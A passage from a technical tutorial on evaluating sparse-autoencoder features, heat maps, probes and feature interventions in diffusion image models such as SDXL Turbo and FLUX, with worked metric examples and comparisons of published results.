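| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

SAE features were more specific than neurons in every block, but only slightly in mid.0. Principal components were no more specific than neurons. In down.2.1, the first 50 scored 0.66 and the full set 0.58, almost the same as random images. Scores also varied a lot between features. The standard deviation among SAE features in down.2.1 was 0.10, so if the scores are roughly normal, about one feature in seven is less specific than the average neuron.

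This score compares whole images, which Surkov and colleagues rank by the feature's activation averaged over all 256 positions. An image where the feature has an activation of 20 at two positions, both on coat buttons, averages 0.16. It would rank below an image with a faint activation of 0.5 across the whole background, which averages 0.5. For local features, it is better to choose examples by the highest activation at any single position.

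The encoder also has to be sensitive to the property being tested. Surkov and colleagues suspected that up.0.1 handles colour and texture, so they measured colour directly. They computed each feature's activation-weighted average colour, then the average distance of the activating pixels from it. The distance was 73.8 in up.0.1, between 84.7 and 86.3 in the other blocks, and 90.7 for random prompts, on a scale up to 765. Their texture score, the CLIP similarity between an image and the word "texture", is harder to trust because images made by activating up.0.1 features on an empty prompt scored 0.20, higher than the 0.18 of photographs from a real texture dataset.

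### Weighting images by activation

Coherence uses 64 patches and ignores the rest. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score that uses every image and weights each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m\,e_n^\top e_m}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m}
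=\frac{\big\|\sum_n a_n e_n\big\|^2-\sum_n a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n a_n\big)^2-\sum_n a_n^2}.$$

Here $e_n$ is the unit-length embedding of image $n$, and $a_n$ is the feature's activation on that image, scaled to between 0 and 1. The second form takes one pass through the data, which makes the score practical for large image sets. The researcher can use patches instead of whole images.

The weighting can change whether a feature appears to have one meaning. Suppose a "red fabric" feature has an activation of 20 on 64 patches and 2 on 936 others. The strong patches have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. Coherence is 0.5. But pairs of strong patches carry only about 16% of the total weight, so the monosemanticity score is 0.25, barely above the 0.2 of unrelated patches. Both scores are correct because the feature has a clear meaning when it is strongly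 active, but most of its total activation comes from patches that don't share that meaning.

*RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related weighting to search for attributes that a model has learned but rarely generates. For each feature, it averages the images' CLIP embeddings, weighted by the feature's activation, and measures the cosine distance between this average and the mean embedding of the whole image set. Features that have a large distance and are rarely active rank highest.

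That distance tends to be large for rare features even when they are meaningless. If random images have an average similarity of $c_0$, the mean of $n$ random images has a cosine with the overall mean of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-c_0)/(n c_0)}}.$$

At $c_0=0.57$, a set of five random images has a distance of 0.068, and a set of 500 has a distance of 0.0008. A feature active on five unrelated images would therefore seem about 90 times as distinctive as one active on 500. Comparing each feature with random sets of the same size corrects for this.

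When Sreelatha and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], they found more high-scoring features without a clear meaning than in U-Nets, many with activations spread over the whole image. They suggest that channels in a U-Net's bottleneck correspond more closely to image regions than channels in the FLUX layer they recorded. They inspected examples for only one prompt, "a photo of a doctor", so the comparison gives a reason to check FLUX features carefully but does not measure a difference between the architectures.

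### Automated interpretation

Similarity scores can show that patches have something in common but not what it is. Automated interpretation adds a description and tests it. The researcher gives a vision-language model some images that activate the feature, with the active regions marked, and some that don't, and asks for a short description. She then gives a judge the description and new images without their activations. The judge predicts which images activate the feature or, in a harder version, which cells of a grid laid over each image do. The score is how well these predictions match the real activations.

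A high score on a balanced test can overstate how well the description works on ordinary images. Suppose the judge says yes to 90% of the images that activate the feature and 5% of those that don't. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 92.5%. But if only 1% of ordinary images activate the feature, only about 15% of the images it says yes to will be ones that activate it. The images that don't activate the feature should also include near misses, such as red cars and blue curtains.

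Shabalin and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for FLUX, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and judge. The explainer receives images with the feature's activations painted in blue and describes the common pattern. The judge then receives one image and the description and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its instructions are to be very critical and to mark down vague descriptions.

However, the judge's image also has the activations painted on it, so the judge can confirm that "hats" fits the blue region without having to predict where the region will be. The pipeline also uses the strongest examples, so it can't show whether the feature activates weakly on other things or fails to activate on some hats. An easy improvement would be to paint some images with a different feature's activations and check that the judge rejects them. Language model researchers call a similar test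 fuzzing.

Shabalin and colleagues compared three kinds of unit at layer 18: SAE features, MLP neurons and entries from a dictionary built by ITDA (Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations). ITDA builds its dictionary without gradient descent, by adding real activation vectors that the existing entries reconstruct badly. SAE features and ITDA entries had similar histograms of scores. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few scored extremely well.

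ITDA entries and SAE features scored similarly, but Shabalin and colleagues noticed by eye that ITDA entries mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often captured objects such as hats and faces. They count this as a limitation of the score. Someone looking for a feature that changes hats couldn't tell from the score alone which kind she had.

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o to caption the features of the down.2.1 block. For each feature, they showed it five unrelated images, then a row of images with increasing activation, then the five images with the strongest activation. The captions for the other blocks weren't good enough to use. Some of the published captions are precise ("Yarn and Knitting Textiles"), while others would fit many pictures ("Concept of containment or organized enclosure").

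Surkov and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each feature's caption and images that activated the feature. The average was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for an image generated from the caption itself. The captions also fitted images made by switching on the feature with an empty prompt, with a similarity of 0.19, although GPT-4o had not seen those images.

Surkov and colleagues also ran the reverse check, which they call sensitivity and which tests whether a feature is active in images that should match its caption. This check is rarer and at least as useful. For each feature's caption, they found the 100 most similar prompts in a collection of 1.5 million, generated images from them, and counted how often the feature was active. On average, a feature was active somewhere in 60% of the images and on more than 30% of the image area in 27%. For random prompts,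 the figures were 6% and 0.1%. So the features respond to what their captions describe far more often than chance, but on average a feature was inactive in 40% of the images where its caption suggests it should be active. Surkov and colleagues point out that captions may be imprecise and that SDXL Turbo sometimes doesn't follow its prompt, so not every miss is a failure of the feature.

A description can also pass a check that doesn't involve the feature's activations. Sreelatha and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to describe their rare features, then used two other vision-language models to check whether each described attribute was present in each generated image. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the attributes appeared in about 20% of the images for prompts naming professions, which they take as evidence of rarity. In a separate study, 25 participants counted between 0.70 and 2.64 instances per ten images,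 depending on the profession. But a wrong description would also produce low counts if it named something the model rarely generates. To show that a feature represents "female doctor", they would need to check that it is active on images with female doctors and inactive on the others.

### Finding the odd one out

A low score in automated interpretation can mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* raises this objection to most existing procedures. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), reports tests that leave out the description and were run on language models.

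In intruder detection, a judge sees several examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. For an image model, the researcher could show four activating patches and one intruder, so that guessing succeeds 20% of the time. With 50 trials for one feature, a guessing judge would get 16 or more right only about 3% of the time. The intruder should be similar to the other four patches in position, brightness and sharpness, or the judge may find it without noticing what those four have in common.

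A feature with two meanings can still score well on this test. Suppose half of the feature's patches show red cloth, half show bricks, and the intruder shows a dog. In about half of the trials, the feature's four patches will all show the same thing or split two and two, so the dog is the only patch without a match. In the other half, they will split three and one, and the judge has to guess between the dog and the single cloth or brick patch. The judge will therefore be right about 75% of the time. A high score is good evidence that the feature's patches follow some pattern, but weaker evidence that the feature has only one meaning.

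*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* ran the test with people and with language models, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. The human scores correlated less well with scores from two tests that use descriptions of the feature. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, in which a judge decides from a description whether an example activates the feature. If the agreement between people and models carries over to images, a vision-language model could do most of the judging after its scores are checked against people's on a sample of features.

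The same paper tried a faster method that compares examples using a small embedding model, but its correlation with human intruder detection was only 0.48. Coherence is the closest counterpart for images, so it is reasonable for screening thousands of features but a poor substitute for a judge when the claim is about a single feature.

Earlier experiments on vision networks tested whether people could recognise what a unit responds to without a description. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) showed participants example images for a unit in an image classifier, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were natural images and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, compared with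 50% for guessing. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended this kind of experiment to nine networks. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

### Sampling across the activation range

All of these tests are easier when the examples come from a feature's strongest activations. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, intruder detection and embedding scores were both best for the strongest tenth.

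The researcher should therefore sort the feature's nonzero activations, divide them into ten equal-sized groups, and sample the same number of patches from each, along with patches where the feature is inactive. Activations are usually skewed, so if she spaced her examples evenly between zero and the maximum, as Surkov and colleagues do for the captioning row, most of them could represent a small fraction of the feature's activity.

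Researchers who divide a feature's active patches into groups by activation strength should report a score for each group before combining them, because the combined score depends on how the groups are weighted. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and a judge distinguishes active from inactive patches with 95% accuracy in the strongest group, 80% in the next two and 60% in the other seven, where guessing gives 50%. Counting every active patch equally gives 67.5%. If the strongest group accounts for 40% of the total activation, the next two for 30% and the rest for 30%, weighting by activation gives 80%. Equal weighting suits a claim about what it means for the feature to be active, while activation weighting suits a claim about what the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

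If only the strongest group passes, she can still use the feature with a threshold and a label such as "red fabric when activation exceeds 12". Once she has confirmed the threshold on new images, she should use it in every later test.

### Retraining with another seed

A feature can pass every test above and still be an accident of one training run. To find out, the researcher trains the SAE again on the same activations with a different random seed and looks for the feature in the new dictionary. If the decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$ have length 1, the usual method pairs the features one to one so that the total cosine is as high as possible:

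$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly. The researcher then calculates the share of pairs with a cosine similarity above a threshold, such as 0.7. For large dictionaries, counting pairs of features that are each other's nearest neighbour takes less computation.

Chance matches are weak in a high-dimensional space. With 1,152 channels, the closest of 18,432 random directions has a cosine of about 0.12 with any given direction. Real decoder directions cluster where activations vary most, so random directions drawn with the same covariance would give a higher, more realistic baseline.

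Three things can distort a count of the features that two runs share. Dead features hardly move from their starting values, so they will seem to match perfectly if the runs share an initialisation. Varying the initialisation and comparing only live features avoids this. One run may also split a feature that the other keeps whole. If "red fabric" in one dictionary is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions in another, say red clothing and red curtains, its cosine with each is 0.71. With three such directions the cosine is 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would count the feature as lost even though its content is still there. Finally, features with similar directions may activate differently if their encoders differ, so the comparison should also include the correlation between matched features' activations on the same patches.

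Sreelatha and colleagues matched SAE features to true features by their activations, in a synthetic test where they knew the true features. Over 20 seeds, the rank correlation between the activation frequencies of matched features averaged 0.991. Some of that agreement may come from the matching, since features that are active on the same examples also tend to be active equally often. Sreelatha and colleagues describe the test as near-ideal, and it doesn't measure how many features two SAEs trained on a real model would share.

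Evidence from real models is mixed. Surkov and colleagues cite preliminary results suggesting that different runs on similar data find largely the same features. But Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared between runs, using SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. They also found TopK SAEs less stable than L1 SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This is a concern for diffusion transformers, because centred TopK SAEs did best on coverage in Xu and colleagues' survey. Xu and colleagues trained each dictionary only once, so their survey can't show whether those features would reappear in another run.

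Whether a feature needs to reappear across training runs depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants a direction that makes dresses red, a feature from a single run is enough as long as the intervention works. If she wants to claim that the model itself treats red fabric as a unit, the feature should reappear when she retrains the dictionary with a different seed. She should also retrain before claiming that a feature is absent, since a dictionary may lack a "red fabric" feature because of an unlucky seed. A handful of runs can't establish how often one feature reappears. If it reappears in three of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The share of all live features that reappear is much easier to estimate, and she should report it beside the result for her own feature.

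## Checking features and heat maps against labelled images

A feature's label can be wrong even if its patches are coherent and the feature reappears in every retrained dictionary. To check the label "red fabric", a researcher needs images in which a person or a separate model has marked the red fabric. If her claim is about where the fabric is, she compares the feature's activations with the marked area patch by patch. If her claim is only that an image contains red fabric, one number per image is enough.

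### Measuring overlap

Take a 16×16 grid in which the feature is active on 40 patches, the true mask covers 50, and 30 patches belong to both. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared patches by all the patches in either set:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}=\frac{30}{30+10+20}=0.50.$$

The true positives ($TP$) are the 30 shared patches, the false positives ($FP$) are the 10 active patches outside the mask, and the false negatives ($FN$) are the 20 patches of fabric where the feature is inactive.

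Pixel accuracy is the share of all patches, including background, that the map classifies correctly. Here it is $(30+196)/256=0.88$, much higher than 0.50, but a map with no active patches would get $206/256=0.80$.

Both scores need a map with only two values, so she has to choose a threshold. Average precision doesn't need one. She sorts the patches from highest to lowest activation. At each patch that belongs to the mask, she calculates what share of the patches up to and including that one are in the mask, then she averages these shares. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a random one gives about the mask's share of the grid, which is 0.20 here.

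Papers usually report a mean IoU (mIoU), but what they average varies. For images with one labelled object, *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages the IoU of the object and the IoU of the background. In the example, the background's IoU is $196/226=0.87$, so the mIoU is 0.68. The map with no active patches would get an mIoU of 0.40.

The same paper adds up intersections and unions over all images before dividing, which gives large objects more weight. If a large object has an intersection of 900 pixels and a union of 1,000, and a small one has 10 and 100, the pooled IoU is $910/1100=0.83$, while the average of the two separate IoUs is 0.50.

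### Thresholds, coarse grids and central objects

The threshold can matter as much as the method. Tang and colleagues' DAAM averages a U-Net's cross-attention scores and marks every pixel above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum. Its mIoU was 60.7 (out of 100) with a fraction of 0.4 and 55.4 with 0.5. Helbling and colleagues use the map's mean as the threshold for ConceptAttention. Both rules mark some pixels in every map, so neither can show that an object is absent. An SAE feature has a natural zero, so a researcher can use one absolute threshold for all images, as long as she chooses it on images outside the test set.

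A coarse grid limits the score that even a perfect feature can reach. In a 512-pixel image, each cell of a 16×16 grid is 32 pixels wide. If a red belt 16 pixels high runs across the image inside one row of cells, the best possible map marks the whole row and gets an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.50. On an 8×8 grid, the limit is 0.25. A researcher can estimate this limit for her own images by rounding each true mask to the grid and scoring the rounded mask against the original.

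She also needs a baseline for position, because photographers and image generators tend to put the main object in the middle. A fixed 8×8 square at the centre of the 16×16 grid has 64 patches. If it contains 40 of the 50 patches of fabric, its IoU is $40/74=0.54$, which is higher than the feature's IoU in the example, even though the square doesn't depend on the image. A stronger baseline uses the average of the true masks from other images with the same kind of object as its prediction.

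### From DAAM to ConceptAttention

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped at random. They outlined the objects by hand. At the 0.4 threshold, DAAM scored 60.7 on the ordinary captions and 58.3 on the swapped ones. A mask covering the whole image scored 21.1 and 19.3, and CLIPSeg, a network trained for segmentation, scored 71.6 and 70.9.

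Adjectives have no outline to compare a heat map with, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps. On a five-point scale, people rated the adjective maps close to "good". But Tang and colleagues also found that the maps for descriptive adjectives extend far beyond the objects they describe, so a DAAM map for "red" would be weak evidence about which object the model is making red.

Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on FLUX.1[schnell] with real photographs. One dataset was ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images from 445 categories, mostly with one central object. They also used 930 single-class images from PascalVOC and, in a separate test, 1,449 PascalVOC images that can contain several classes. They assumed the classes in each image were known and added fixed background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". In the multi-class test, they assigned each patch to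 the highest-scoring concept.

| Method | Network | ImageNet mIoU | ImageNet average precision | VOC single-class mIoU | VOC single-class average precision | VOC multi-class mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.04 | 90.45 | 76.45 | 90.19 | 51.39 |
| Cross-attention | FLUX | 59.90 | 87.23 | 54.77 | 89.08 | 27.04 |
| DAAM | SDXL U-Net | 64.56 | 88.79 | 55.95 | 88.34 | 10.97 |
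| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.50 | 81.61 | 56.24 | 84.79 | 38.10 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.44 | 86.12 | 64.33 | 88.90 | – |

ConceptAttention is best in every column, but the columns aren't equally informative. DINO's attention map doesn't depend on a word, yet on ImageNet it comes within two points of ConceptAttention, so a method can do well there just by finding the main object. The multi-class test requires the right word for each region, and ConceptAttention's lead is much larger there.

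On single-class PascalVOC, ConceptAttention beats FLUX's ordinary cross-attention by 21.7 points on mIoU but by only 1.1 on average precision. Cross-attention therefore ranks the pixels almost as well, and much of the mIoU gap probably comes from thresholding each map at its mean.

### Later comparisons on SD3.5 and FLUX

*AnchorDiff* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and found the same pattern. On SD3.5 with single-class PascalVOC images, ConceptAttention had a much higher mIoU than cross-attention (71.56 versus 58.01), but their average precision was almost the same (92.24 versus 92.44).

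Zhang and Zhang's results for older methods are harder to reconcile with Helbling and colleagues'. On ImageNet-Segmentation, Helbling and colleagues report 47.62 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2, while Zhang and Zhang report 72.09. The higher score would make DAAM, a 2022 method applied to a U-Net, about as good as ConceptAttention on SD3.5, which scores 72.04. The 72.04 may be a copying error, because the same pair of scores, 72.04 and 88.48, also appears for ConceptAttention on SD3 with the other dataset. A 24-point difference for one method is larger than most differences between methods, so researchers should run every baseline themselves instead of copying scores from earlier papers.

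AnchorDiff itself takes only the single strongest point from a concept's attention map and spreads outward from it along patches that the image's self-attention links together. It reached 77.29 on ImageNet-Segmentation and 81.53 on PascalVOC with SD3.5. Zhang and Zhang designed it to stop a map for one object from spilling onto a similar one, and they built a dataset of 1,272 images with two or three easily confused objects. For a response map $H$, they measure the spill as

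$$\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{other objects}}H(p)}{\sum_{p\in\text{target or other objects}}H(p)}.$$

The ratio is 0.5 for a map that is uniform over two objects of equal size. It suits the red fabric feature well because, if a woman in a red dress stands beside a red car, it measures what share of the activation on the two objects falls on the car.

*Seg4Diff* (2025) includes results for FLUX.1[dev], using the attention from image patches to words in a single layer. On PascalVOC it reports 89.2 for SD3, 86.1 for SD3.5 and 83.1 for FLUX. On ADE20K, whose scenes contain many more kinds of object, the same models score 34.2, 30.7 and 23.9.

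The PascalVOC scores are less impressive than they look. The prompt for each photograph lists only the classes that are in it, and the scoring leaves out the background. 930 of the 1,449 validation photographs contain only one class, so every scored pixel in them seems to have only one possible answer. Small processing choices also affect the scores. On COCO-Object, rescaling each word's map to run from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 61.8 to 57.0.

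Published results differ on which layer of FLUX gives the best maps. *Seg4Diff* selects layers 12 and 17. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) compared all 57 blocks on 100 generated images and got the highest IoU from the last of the 19 double-stream blocks. Helbling and colleagues found that later layers did better and that combining all the layers they tested did best. These tests used different images, noise levels and kinds of map, so a researcher should choose the layer on a separate set of her own images.

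### Real photographs and generated images

People have already outlined the objects in datasets such as PascalVOC, and every method can run on the same photographs. But a diffusion model takes a noisy latent as input, so the researcher has to encode each photograph and add noise to the result. In a rectified-flow model such as FLUX, the noisy latent at $t=0.5$ is an equal mix of the encoded photograph and noise.

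The amount of noise affects the score. Helbling and colleagues got their best maps from the middle of the schedule, not from the cleanest latents as they had expected, and settled on timestep 500 of 1,000. Seg4Diff uses step 8 of 28. Timestep numbers from different samplers don't correspond, so a report should give the weights of image and noise. The noise is random, so averaging over several draws makes the result more stable. Instead of adding random noise, Zhang and Zhang run the sampler backwards from the photograph and read the activations at the midpoint.

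Generated images are better than photographs for testing claims about how the model produces a picture. A noised photograph of a dress still contains traces of the dress, so a matching map shows only that the network detects what is in its input. In the first step of generation, the input is pure noise, so a map that matches the dress in the finished picture shows that the activations carry information about a dress that isn't yet in the input.

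The drawback is that these images come without labels. Tang and colleagues labelled theirs by hand, while the FLUX comparison of 57 blocks took its masks from SAM, a general-purpose segmenter. Zhang and Zhang inspected automatic masks by hand. Automatic masks, like any other automatic scorer, need checking against a hand-labelled sample, because a researcher can't show that a feature is more accurate than the masks she scores it against.

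### Naming features and predicting the layout

Tinaz and colleagues used automatic masks to name SAE features. They trained separate SAEs on three blocks of Stable Diffusion v1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps, then generated images from 40,000 new prompts. One model listed the objects in each image, a detector located them and SAM outlined them. To compare a feature with an object, Tinaz and colleagues rescaled the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1 and marked the areas above 0.1. If the IoU between the marked areas and the object's mask exceeded 0.5, they gave the feature the object's name. A feature could have several names.

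A rule like this can give object names to features that respond only to position. Tinaz and colleagues found features that are active only in particular corners or along the edges, whatever the image shows. A feature that is always active in the bottom half of the image would have an IoU of 0.83 with a road that fills the bottom 60%, and would be labelled "road". Requiring the overlap to pass in a minimum share of the images where the feature is active would help, as would comparing the feature with masks from other images.

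They then used the names to predict the layout of the finished picture. At each position, they took the most active features and averaged the word embeddings (vectors that are close together for related words) of those features' names. To locate a church, they marked the positions where this average was close enough to the embedding of "church". They did this for the nouns in 5,000 more prompts and compared the predictions with the automatic masks.

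At the first step, the U-Net's bottleneck already gave a mean IoU of about 0.26. Measured accuracy rose until the middle of generation and then levelled off, though Tinaz and colleagues give the later values only in a plot. The bottleneck was the least accurate of the three blocks, which they attribute to its 8×8 grid. The automatic masks were often less accurate than the predictions at the last step, so the features may have kept improving after measured accuracy levelled off.

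The value of 0.26 is interesting because the predicted image at that step shows nothing recognisable. However, it is not far above the 0.19 to 0.21 that a mask of the whole image scored on Tang and colleagues' different set of pictures. Skies are usually at the top and people near the middle, so part of the score may come from the prompt alone. A researcher could test this by predicting each picture's layout from the activations of another picture with the same prompt and different noise. If the IoU stayed at 0.26, the activations would show only where such objects usually go. Tinaz and colleagues were also able to move objects by editing features at this step, which is a different kind of evidence.

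Their score leaves out nouns that the detector didn't find in the finished image, so it measures how well the features locate objects that appeared. Predicting a church that the model never drew doesn't lower the score.

### Detecting a concept with one feature

To test a claim that a feature indicates when something is present in an image, the researcher can compare the feature's highest activation in each image with a threshold. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test images, 100 contain red fabric. The feature's highest activation exceeds a threshold of 12 in 120 images, and 80 of those contain red fabric. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is $80/120=0.67$. Its recall, the share of red-fabric images that it detects, is $80/100=0.80$.

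Precision falls when red fabric is rarer in the test set, whereas the AUROC doesn't depend on the mix and needs no threshold.

The AUROC can be misleading for sparse features. If a feature is active on 60 of the 100 red-fabric images and on no other images, every detection is correct. But the other 40 red-fabric images tie with the negatives at zero, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.60+0.40\times0.5=0.80$. A feature that is active on every image, and on average 1.2 standard deviations stronger when there is red fabric, also gets about 0.80, although no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Reporting precision and recall beside the AUROC distinguishes the two kinds of feature.

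The choice of negative images matters even more. A researcher testing a red-fabric feature should compute one AUROC against red things that aren't fabric and another against fabric that isn't red, and report the lower one. The high AUROC of Xu and colleagues' nudity feature likewise holds only for the kind of negatives they used.

### Probes

If no feature detects red fabric well, the model may still represent it in a way that the dictionary missed. A linear probe tests for this. It is a logistic regression, trained on labelled images, that predicts the label from the activation vector $x$ while the diffusion model stays fixed:

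$$p(\text{red fabric}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}.$$

A probe on 1,152 channels can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 1,153 images, including a random one, so only its performance on new images is informative. If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on new images and the best single feature reaches 0.80, most of the information about the label lies outside that feature.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained classifiers on activations from several diffusion models. They gave the models noised real photographs and an empty prompt, and the classifiers predicted categories such as the breed of a cat or dog. The classifier has four convolutional layers and 40 million parameters, so unlike a linear classifier, it can compute distinctions that the activations don't contain in a simple form. The table gives its accuracy on the 37 breeds of the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset,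 where guessing would give about 3%.

| Model | Layer | Timestep 25 of 1,000 | Timestep 200 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 69.97% | 68.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second upsampling block | 88.61% | 86.89% |
| DiT | Block 10 | 87.49% | 80.89% |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.61% | 83.02% |

A classifier can clearly recover breed from the middle of the DiT, about as well as from the best U-Net layer. But Kim and colleagues don't report results for the same classifier trained directly on the noisy latents, which would show how much the DiT contributes. At timestep 25 a latent is almost clean, so a network with 40 million parameters could learn a good deal about breeds from the latent alone.

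Kim and colleagues also trained SAEs and measured whether the ten images that most strongly activate each feature belong to one class. Their purity score is the standard deviation of the class labels, and a lower score is better. In the DiT, the score was 10.18 at block 6, 9.05 at block 14 and 9.84 at block 22, which they take as evidence that the middle block has the most class-specific features.

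This score treats the labels as quantities. A feature whose ten images are split evenly between breeds 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5, but one split evenly between breeds 1 and 37 has a standard deviation of 18, although both are equally mixed. Ten labels drawn at random from 37 would give about 10, so even block 14 is only slightly better than chance. The share of the ten images that belong to the most common breed would be a better score, because it doesn't depend on how the breeds are numbered.

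Prompts can also give a probe the answer. When Kim and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with one naming the breed that CLIP had predicted, accuracy at the Stable Diffusion bottleneck rose from 69.97% to 85.25%. The classifier could now read CLIP's prediction from the activations. In the same way, a probe for red dresses will succeed in any layer that receives the words "red dress", even if the dress comes out grey. The researcher should train and test the probe on prompts that don't mention colour, and label the images by what they show.

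A network may contain the information being tested for even when the score is low. *MMDiff* (2026) trained a decoder to segment PascalVOC images from frozen FLUX features and got an mIoU of 50.2. Adding concept attention maps from the same frozen network raised it to 63.8, so the first score understated how well the network could locate the objects.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information either. Like an SAE feature, a probe can track "red" perfectly in a direction that no later layer uses. The probe may also rely on something that merely appears alongside red fabric in the training images, such as theatre curtains and stages.

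For the same reason, the probe's weights are a poor guide to what to edit. If the activations with and without red fabric have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and both are normally distributed, the best linear probe has

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives extra weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, because small differences are easy to detect there. Adding $w$ to an activation can therefore produce one that the model never would. The difference of means, $\mu_1-\mu_0$, is usually a more sensible direction to try, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

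## Measuring what happens when a feature is changed

To test whether the model uses a feature to draw red fabric, a researcher generates two images of a woman in a grey dress from the same prompt and noise, changes the feature in one run, and compares the images. The result depends on how the feature is changed and by how much, so the researcher has to report both.

### Ablation, amplification and transport

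Let $x_p$ be the activation at patch $p$, $z_{p,i}$ the activation of feature $i$ there, and $d_i$ the feature's decoder direction. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution:

$$x'_p=x_p-z_{p,i}\,d_i.$$

Amplification adds a multiple of the contribution:

$$x'_p=x_p+\beta\,z_{p,i}\,d_i.$$

Setting $\beta=1$ doubles the feature's contribution, and $\beta=-1$ is the same as ablating the feature. Values below $-1$ push the activation in the opposite direction.

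Neither edit does anything at a patch where the feature is inactive. Amplifying "red fabric" can deepen a faint red, but turning a grey dress red requires adding a fixed amount of $d_i$ at every patch of the dress.

Ablation can also remove less of a feature than the formula implies. Suppose the feature's encoder weights have a dot product of 0.7 with its decoder direction. Ablating an activation of 10 then lowers the encoder's input to that feature by only 7, so running the SAE on the edited activation still gives the feature a value of 3. Re-encoding a sample of edited activations is a useful way to check for this.

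Transport copies features from one generation, the donor, into another, the recipient. For example, the donor could be an image of a red dress and the recipient an image of a grey one, both made from the same noise. If $A$ is the set of features to add and $B$ the set to remove, then

$$x'_p=x_p+\alpha\Big(\sum_{i\in A}M^{\mathrm{don}}_p z^{\mathrm{don}}_{p,i}\,d_i-\sum_{i\in B}M^{\mathrm{rec}}_p z^{\mathrm{rec}}_{p,i}\,d_i\Big),$$

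where each mask $M$ is 1 inside the dress in that image and 0 elsewhere. The added values come from a real generation, so they have a realistic size and spatial pattern. The drawback is that she needs a donor image that already shows the change.

A strength such as $\alpha=5$ means little without the size of the activations. Xu and colleagues therefore scale each push to the activations' length:

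$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u.$$

Here $\hat u$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and $R(t)$ is the root-mean-square length of the residual vectors in 200 unedited generations at the same block and step. A setting of $\rho=0.30$ is then the same relative push at every step. FLUX's residual vectors grow about tenfold during generation, and a push of fixed length 3 would be 30% of a vector of length 10 but only 3% of a vector of length 100.

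However, $R(t)$ includes the mean activation, which can make a large push look small. In the earlier example, 1,152 channels each have variance 1, and one has a mean of 100. A typical vector has a length of about 106 but lies only about 34 from the mean vector. A push with $\rho=0.30$ has a length of about 32, which is nearly the typical distance from the mean. Reporting the push relative to both the typical length and the typical distance from the mean avoids this problem.

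The strength of an edit also depends on how many layers and denoising steps a researcher applies it to. Xu and colleagues edited one block at every denoising step. For their examples on FLUX, Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE at layer 18 and added the feature to the output of every layer from there on. The same nominal strength is a much larger intervention in the second case.

### Why one strength is not enough

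The on-target effect is how much of the intended change an intervention produces, and the off-target change is how much else it alters. Both depend on the intervention's strength, but they grow at different rates.

Part of the reason is normalisation. A diffusion transformer normalises each token before every sublayer, so making a vector longer doesn't make the sublayer's input longer. If a push of length $\rho R(t)$ is perpendicular to an activation of length $R(t)$, normalisation multiplies the original content by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ and gives the added direction a weight of $\rho/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. At $\rho=0.30$ these are 0.96 and 0.29. At $\rho=1.50$, the top of Xu and colleagues' range, they are 0.55 and 0.83. Five times the strength gives less than three times as much of the new direction, and the sublayer receives only about half of the token's original content.

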